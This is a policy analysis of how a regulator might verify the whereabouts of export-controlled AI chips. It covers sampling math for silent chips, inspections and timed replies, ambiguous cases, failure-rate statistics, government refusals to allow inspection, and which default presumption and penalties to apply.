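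The verifier's confidence after a clean sample depends partly on how suspicious it was beforehand. Suppose it thought 25 diverted chips and none were equally likely. After 43 clean checks, the chance that the 25 exist falls from 50% to about 9%. That chance would be higher if the verifier had started with stronger suspicions, so a clean sample doesn't by itself make the verifier 90% sure that nothing is wrong.

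### The chips that no longer exist

The calculation assumes that the verifier can check every chip it samples. Stored chips can go to an embassy, and an inspector can visit air-gapped ones. But 300 of the 500 chips are scrapped, and a random sample of 43 would include about 26 of them. If a shredder has left only mixed fragments, the verifier can't check those 26.

Smugglers could exploit this by declaring diverted chips destroyed. If the owners of all 25 diverted chips do so and nobody keeps remains, the verifier could inspect every other chip on the list and find nothing wrong. The detection rate would fall from 90% to zero, however many stored and air-gapped chips the verifier sampled.

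If disposition firms keep the crushed packages, an inspector can ask to see them. For each chip in the sample, the owner then has to produce either the working chip or its crushed package. A sample of 43 would contain two diverted chips on average, and the owner would have neither for those. At the storage cost assumed for the stronger certificate, keeping the packages adds $2.50 per chip, so it is one of the cheapest ways to protect the sampling plan.

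Remains can also be fake, so a check can miss a diverted chip. If each check exposed a diverted chip only half the time, the verifier would need about 88 checks instead of 43. That is still possible, but if the remains were untraceable fragments, no number of checks would be enough.

### From an automatic email to an inspector

Physical checks are slow and costly, so a verifier should let cheaper records clear as many chips as they can first. A sequence might look like this, with deadlines that are only suggestions:

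| Step | Assumed deadline after the timeout | What happens | What sends a chip to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic query | Same day | Software emails the owner, looks for a wider outage and tries the chip again | It stays silent |
| 2. Filing | Day 7 | The owner declares a reason, a place and a custodian | Always, except that a chip with no filing goes straight to step 5 |
| 3. Document match | Day 10 | Staff compare serial numbers and dates with the attestation log, the disposition firm and the courier | A record is missing or conflicts with another, or the chip comes up in a random sample |
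| 4. Video or return request | Day 14 | Staff direct a live tour, or the owner sends chosen chips to a nearby office | The chip fails to appear, or the owner refuses |
| 5. Inspection | Day 30 | An inspector tests the hardware or examines the remains | The inspector finds a replica or an empty rack, and a criminal investigation begins |

The first step removes most of the false alarms from broken routers and servers, leaving the 500 chips in the example. At the second and third steps, the verifier sorts these chips by what their owners claim. Suppose the smugglers declare their 20 uncertified chips stored and everyone else tells the truth. The verifier then has about 247 chips with certificates, 60 declared destroyed without a certificate, 144 declared stored and 50 declared air-gapped.

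Requesting the return of 15 random chips from the stored group gives a 90% chance of exposing at least one of the 20 diverted chips in it. That is about a third of the 43 checks needed without sorting, because sorting by the filings leaves these diverted chips in a smaller group. The five diverted chips with false certificates are harder to find because they make up only 2% of the certified group. A 90% chance of finding one would require 91 examinations of remains.

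A verifier can't know in advance which claim the smugglers will choose. If they learn that only chips declared as stored face return requests, they will declare their chips air-gapped instead. The air-gapped group would then contain 20 diverted chips and about 50 lawful ones. Checking seven at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of the diverted chips, but an inspector would have to visit the sites. The verifier should therefore check some chips in every group, including those with perfect certificates.

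The verifier also has to decide how much suspicion justifies a check. Suppose a return request costs $500 in courier fees and staff time, and finding a diverted chip is worth $30,000, roughly the price assumed earlier for a new one. A request then pays for itself if the chance of diversion is above

$500 ÷ $30,000 ≈ 1.7%

At this threshold, a chip with no certificate (7.9%) is clearly worth checking, and one with an ordinary certificate (2.0%) is only just worth checking. A chip with a witnessed certificate (0.1%) isn't worth checking, except for the few that the verifier checks to keep the witnesses honest. A government might value finding a diverted chip at much more than the chip's price, because one such chip can lead investigators to a smuggling ring. A government that did so would check more chips.

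The verifier should skip some steps if a certificate is dated before the chip's last attestation, or if two owners claim the same serial number, because another email would mainly give a smuggler time to make a false story consistent. It should first check its own records to rule out a typing error, then send an inspector. If the verifier finds that one of an owner's chips was diverted, it should stop random sampling for that owner and account for every chip the owner has.

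Refusal is harder to interpret. Shavit compares it to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit and would treat it as a sign of guilt. That is reasonable for a warehouse owner who won't send in one boxed chip out of 100. A military laboratory may have good reasons to refuse the same request, so the verifier should offer to visit instead. An owner who turns down every option gives stronger grounds for suspicion.

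Avellar and Grunewald recommend much the same order, with timed replies as a continuous first check, periodic video checks as corroboration, and visits for high-risk exports or anomalies. They stress that these methods only detect violations. Somebody still has to investigate and impose penalties, and BIS is short of staff and modern technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap.

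### What CSET's simulation compared

The best available cost study comes from Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, who wrote CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) and a companion cost analysis. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they first judged whether each of five kinds of location check was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

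CSET disagrees here with Avellar and Grunewald, who rate random return requests as highly effective and video as moderately effective. They acknowledge that these ratings are based on their own judgement rather than tests. If CSET is right, the fourth step of the sequence is the weakest. A verifier could still use it to find owners who can't produce a chip, but should hesitate to clear an owner based on a video tour. Requiring every returned chip to sign a challenge would address part of the security objection.

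CSET compared timed replies and inspections in a simulation of more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections never gave better value than timed replies. Feldgoise nevertheless told Tavenner that timed replies have serious limitations and that inspections are especially useful for follow-up enforcement.

CSET's summary of the cost study does not specify how the simulation treated chips that never respond. The choice could matter a great deal. If a missed reply counts as a detection, the network of landmark servers finds all 25 diverted chips in the example at almost no cost, but it also flags 475 lawful ones. If only a reply from the wrong place counts, the network finds none of the 25. A third option is to count a chip as detected only after someone has investigated the missed reply, in which case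 the total should include the cost of that follow-up.

A rough calculation shows that the third option can still favour timed replies. Suppose the 500 silent chips come from a registry of 50,000, all 25 diverted chips are among them, and a physical check costs $500. Checking the whole registry would cost $25 million, or $1 million for each diverted chip found. If a reply network costs $2 per registered chip, the verifier would spend $100,000 on the network and $250,000 on checking only the silent chips. The total is $14,000 for each diverted chip found, about a seventieth as much, because diverted chips make up 5% of the silent chips but only 0.05% of the registry.

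The saving depends on diverted chips no longer replying. If smugglers fake replies for 12 of the 25, following up on every chip that stops replying finds only the other 13. The cost rises to about $27,000 per diverted chip found, which still looks like excellent value, but that figure doesn't account for the 12 that the network missed. To have any chance of finding those, the verifier has to inspect some chips that reply on time from the right address.

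## Cases the records cannot tell apart

Two explanations for a silent chip can leave exactly the same records. By Bayes' rule, records that are equally likely under both explanations don't change the odds of diversion, so the verifier can't use them to choose between the two, however carefully it reads them. To change the odds, the verifier needs a new observation whose result would probably differ between the two explanations.

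Identifying the chip more precisely doesn't remove this limit. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) studies a way to locate rented chips that don't offer cryptographic attestation, using small differences in delay across each processor as a fingerprint. An operator can still slow or stop the replies, however precise the fingerprint is.

Six situations of this kind are likely to come up in a chip registry, and they need different observations to resolve them.

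### Stored, or diverted and not yet switched on

Suppose the verifier has a delivery record for a server with eight chips, a filing that gives the address of a warehouse in Penang, and no attestations. The server may be in Penang, or it may be in Shenzhen, waiting for a rack and a power supply. The records are the same in both cases because the server is powered off and can't send attestations.

The cheapest useful test is to request the return of one chip, which a courier would collect from the warehouse for the $500 assumed earlier. Avellar and Grunewald would investigate further if the chip never came, arrived late or showed signs of tampering. Waiting to see whether the chips attest again costs even less. If the filing gives March as the date of reuse, a lawful chip should begin to attest then, but a diverted one could already have been running since January.

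A return request doesn't help if the server really is in Penang and the owner has secretly agreed to sell it to a restricted buyer next month. The chip would arrive on time and sign correctly. No test of the hardware can separate this owner from an honest one, because they differ only in what they plan to do. Evidence of plans has to come from people, as with the encrypted messages the Department of Justice describes in the Super Micro case, which discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme. Investigators can rarely get such messages before they have a suspect.

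### Still behind the air gap, or gone since the last visit

An inspector counts 200 working chips at an approved air-gapped site on 1 March and plans to return on 1 September. On 1 June the verifier has a clean inspection report and three months without attestations, as it would expect from an air-gapped site. It would have the same records if somebody had removed the chips on 2 March.

If all 200 chips have gone, the electricity meter should show it, since their servers can draw up to 255 kW. If only ten have gone, someone has to visit. The timing of visits matters here. An owner who knows the schedule can lend the chips out for five months and have them back by September, with no chance of being caught. If visits instead come at random times, averaging two a year, the chance that one falls within an absence is

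1 − e^(−t/6)

where t is the length of the absence in months. That gives 15% for one month and 39% for three. An owner who does it four times, for three months each, has an 86% chance of being caught at least once. These figures assume that the inspector arrives with too little notice for anyone to fly the chips back, which a classified site may not accept.

Even on a surprise visit, an inspector can't tell a chip that never left from one that came back last week, unless each server has a numbered, tamper-evident seal that covers the whole period between visits. Staff would have to break the seal to make a repair, so at a site with many repairs the inspector would find many broken seals and have to trust the log that explains them. A missed removal is hard to correct later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that lost or stolen chips are hard to find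 again because they look like any other computer equipment from a distance.

### A true certificate for the wrong chip

If an owner has copied a working chip's serial number onto a dead one, as described earlier, an honest firm and an honest witness will certify the wrong chip. Checking the firm's reputation or the witness's signature adds nothing, because the certificate correctly reports what the witness saw. (A die salvaged from an honestly scrapped board would leave the same records.)

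The easiest test is still to have the chip sign a challenge just before it is crushed. For older chips that can't attest, the fingerprint method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* might work instead, if someone recorded the chip's pattern of delays earlier. Both tests require a chip that still works.

The verifier can investigate where a substituted dead chip came from. Each dead chip has its own identity, and the memory and board often carry further markings. If an inspector finds a second serial number on the remains, the registry may show that the chip belonged to someone else, who had already reported it dead. A cheat therefore needs dead chips that no other owner has to account for. Requiring owners to hand in the remains of every registered chip would make these scarcer, but repair shops in Shenzhen presumably see plenty that aren't on any registry.

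### Diverted before the first attestation

If somebody diverts a chip between the factory and the data centre, before it has ever attested, there are no attestations to stop and the verifier has only an export record. The records would look the same if the chip were still at sea, in a crate, or with a lawful buyer who hadn't enrolled it.

Real smuggling often follows this route. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price assumed earlier for one eight-chip server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025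 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts that went through companies without the proper credentials. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and thinks the true number is almost certainly higher.

The easiest check is to compare the list of chips that manufacturers have sold with the list of chips that have attested at least once. This requires registering chips at the factory. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so few sites would need to register them.

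The second list will always be shorter, because some chips are still on their way. A receipt rule would deal with most of these by requiring the buyer to either get each chip to attest or declare it stored within, say, 14 days of delivery. A chip with neither record would go straight onto the verifier's list. A smuggler could still file a false storage declaration, but the verifier would then have an address and could request the chip's return.

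### An owner that no longer exists

Suppose 200 chips have stopped attesting their location. The verifier's email to their owner bounces, and the company register shows that the owner dissolved in April. The owner may have been an honest cloud provider that went bankrupt and left its servers with a landlord who is owed rent, or a company that a smuggler set up to buy the chips, sell them on and disappear. In either case, nobody is left to file a declaration.

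A few phone calls may establish what happened to the chips. A company that went bankrupt usually has a liquidator, who lists and sells its assets. The liquidator can say who bought the servers, and the landlord knows whether the servers are still in the building. If there was no liquidator, the landlord has never heard of the company, and the company had existed for only eight months, the verifier has good reason to start an investigation.

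It is better to identify the people behind a company before the sale. Avellar and Grunewald recommend more thorough checks on buyers in high-risk cases, including searches of corporate filings for hidden owners, but note that these checks can't be used to monitor the buyer afterwards. Ownership can be hard to trace even while a company is trading. C4ADS describes a web of owners behind Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and says some of these owners may have ties to China.

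The original seller may have no duty to help. According to Avellar and Grunewald, under current rules Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. They must ask questions if they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. The current holder of the chips is bound by US export law, even abroad, but BIS has to find the holder first. One inexpensive remedy would be for the buyer to name a second contact at the time of sale, such as its landlord or lender, who agrees to report on the chips if the buyer can't.

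### Fifty diverted chips among 450 failures

Small diversions can be hidden among ordinary failures, but larger ones may stand out. In a registry of 100,000 chips with the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, the verifier should expect 450 failures a year. If chips fail independently, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total usually varies by chance, is the square root of 450, or about 21. If smugglers took 50 chips and reported them as failures, the total would rise to 500, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce a total that high only about once in 100 years, so the verifier might well investigate.

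However, this assumes that the verifier knows the true failure rate. The 0.45% amounts to about five replacements a year among 1,056 chips, and Cui and colleagues observed only six in all. A count of six has a chance error of about 41% (one divided by the square root of six). For 100,000 chips, 41% of 450 is 184 failures. Combining this with the year's own variation gives

√(184² + 21²) ≈ 185

so 50 extra losses are only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the verifier would have no reason to notice them. The true rate could plausibly produce anything from 160 to 970 failures a year.

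| How the verifier knows the failure rate | Standard deviation of the yearly forecast | 50 extra losses, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody supplies the exact rate | 21 | 2.4 |
| Six replacements on Delta | 185 | 0.3 |
| One year of honest records for 100,000 chips | 30 | 1.7 |
| Five years of honest records for 100,000 chips | 23 | 2.2 |

The last two rows are hard to achieve, because the verifier would have to know that no one had falsified the records. If smugglers had taken 50 chips every year since the registry began, the verifier would treat 500 losses as normal. New chip models may also fail at different rates from old ones, and a bad batch can add more than 50 failures. A smuggler could also report the chips as retired instead of failed. If chips are used for five years, about 20,000 would be retired each year, and 50 more would be a rise of 0.25%.

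Sorting the losses by owner takes almost no effort and may reveal much more than the total. An owner of 2,000 chips should lose about nine a year at Delta's rate, and about 19 at the top of the plausible range. If all 50 diverted chips came from that owner, it would report around 59 losses, which is hard to explain by chance at either rate. But if 50 owners of that size each divert one chip, each reports about ten losses instead of nine.

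The remaining option is to inspect the chips that owners report as failed. If 50 of 500 reported failures are false, inspecting 22 of the 500 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one false report, provided that owners keep the remains of failed chips and inspectors can recognize a substitute.

### When a government refuses an inspection

Most of these observations need permission, which a foreign government can withhold even if the chip's owner is willing. A refusal shows that the government would rather accept the consequences than let the inspector in, but not where the chips are or whether they were ever at the site.

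How much a refusal should raise suspicion depends on how often an honest government would refuse the same request. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the chips have been diverted, and that a government hiding a diversion would refuse 90% of the time. If honest governments refuse 30% of requests to enter a classified laboratory, a refusal raises the chance of diversion to about 14%. If honest governments refuse only 2% of requests to enter an ordinary commercial warehouse, a refusal raises it to about 70%. The percentages are assumptions, but the verifier should not treat the two refusals alike.

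This inference went badly wrong in Iraq. The Iraqi government obstructed UN weapons inspectors during the 1990s, and the US and British governments took this as a sign that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives two ways to treat a refusal to cooperate. The verifier could presume a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the rules could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second option is safer for chips, because BIS could refuse further licences when no inspection took place, without claiming that anyone had diverted chips. This rule would be fairer still if the licence stated it before the chips were shipped, and if the host government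 had agreed to inspections of any site it controls.

BIS has used a similar approach. In October 2022 it announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, it would start to add the company to its Unverified List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. After another 60 days it would start to move the company to the stricter Entity List. That December it removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after checks had gone ahead, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because their government was still preventing checks. This approach puts pressure on governments, but it can also punish a company that would willingly have allowed the check.

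After a refusal, the verifier can still escalate in steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with requests for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control, then moving to focused investigations and more intrusive checks. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the other side turn off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation. That would work poorly for silent chips, because the verifier couldn't tell whether they had been turned off.

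### Who should bear the doubt

Some chips will remain unexplained after every affordable check, so the regulator needs a default rule. Treating unexplained silence as diversion penalizes honest owners who lost a certificate or used a careless disposition firm. Presuming innocence until diversion is shown lets smugglers keep their profits and exposes the public to the risks of how the chips are used.

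The choice depends on how many of the unexplained chips are diverted and how much each mistake costs. Let p be the share diverted, M the harm from letting one diverted chip go, and F the harm from penalizing one honest chip. Presuming diversion does less harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

In the earlier example, 25 of the 500 silent chips, or 5%, were diverted. Penalizing all 500 would be justified only if a missed diversion did more than 19 times as much harm as a false penalty. If simple checks narrowed the list to 40 chips, of which ten were diverted, that threshold would fall to three times. A strict rule is therefore much easier to defend after the checks than before them. A lock-out applies the strict rule before the checks, since it stops a silent chip before anyone has heard the owner's explanation.

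A presumption of diversion would also change how owners behave. They would keep better records, respond to queries faster and be more reluctant to put chips behind an air gap. Some would buy chips from a country with no such rule. An honest owner who had lost a certificate would be tempted to buy a forged one, and the forgers could also sell to smugglers.

A presumption of innocence would leave the easiest form of evasion open. It would also weaken the evidence, because honest owners would have less reason to pay for certificates and keep the remains of scrapped chips. In the earlier example, 60 of the 300 scrapped chips had no certificate. If only 40% of owners got one instead of 80%, 180 would have none. If owners also diverted twenty chips and falsely declared them destroyed, those chips would make up a tenth of the uncertified group instead of a quarter, and would be harder to find.

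A regulator doesn't have to use the same default for every purpose. A prosecutor seeking a prison sentence has to prove that the person diverted the chips, but an official deciding whether to sell the same owner another 2,000 chips can reasonably ask what happened to the last 2,000. The June draft of the Chip Security Act offered by Huizenga allows this. It contains no presumption that a reported chip has been diverted, even if Commerce adopts the optional reporting rule. Commerce could also require security mechanisms that vary by region and party, so it could ask for stronger proof where smuggling is common. Honest owners in those places would bear more of the burden.

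Small, repeated losses warrant something between a full penalty and none. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests imposing part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability, so that nobody can build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones. For chips, this could be a fixed charge for each chip an owner can't account for, whatever the reason. At the prices assumed earlier, a smuggler makes $15,000 by reselling a $30,000 chip, so a charge slightly above $15,000 would remove the profit. An honest owner who couldn't account for two of its 2,000 chips would pay a little over $30,000 on a fleet worth $60 million. A new company with no history might have to pay a deposit in advance, since it could dissolve before paying the charge.

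However, the charge would have to track the black-market price. At the October asking price in mainland China, an H200 would sell for over $110,000. If a smuggler could still buy the chips for $30,000 each, the charge would have to be more than twice the purchase price to remove the profit.
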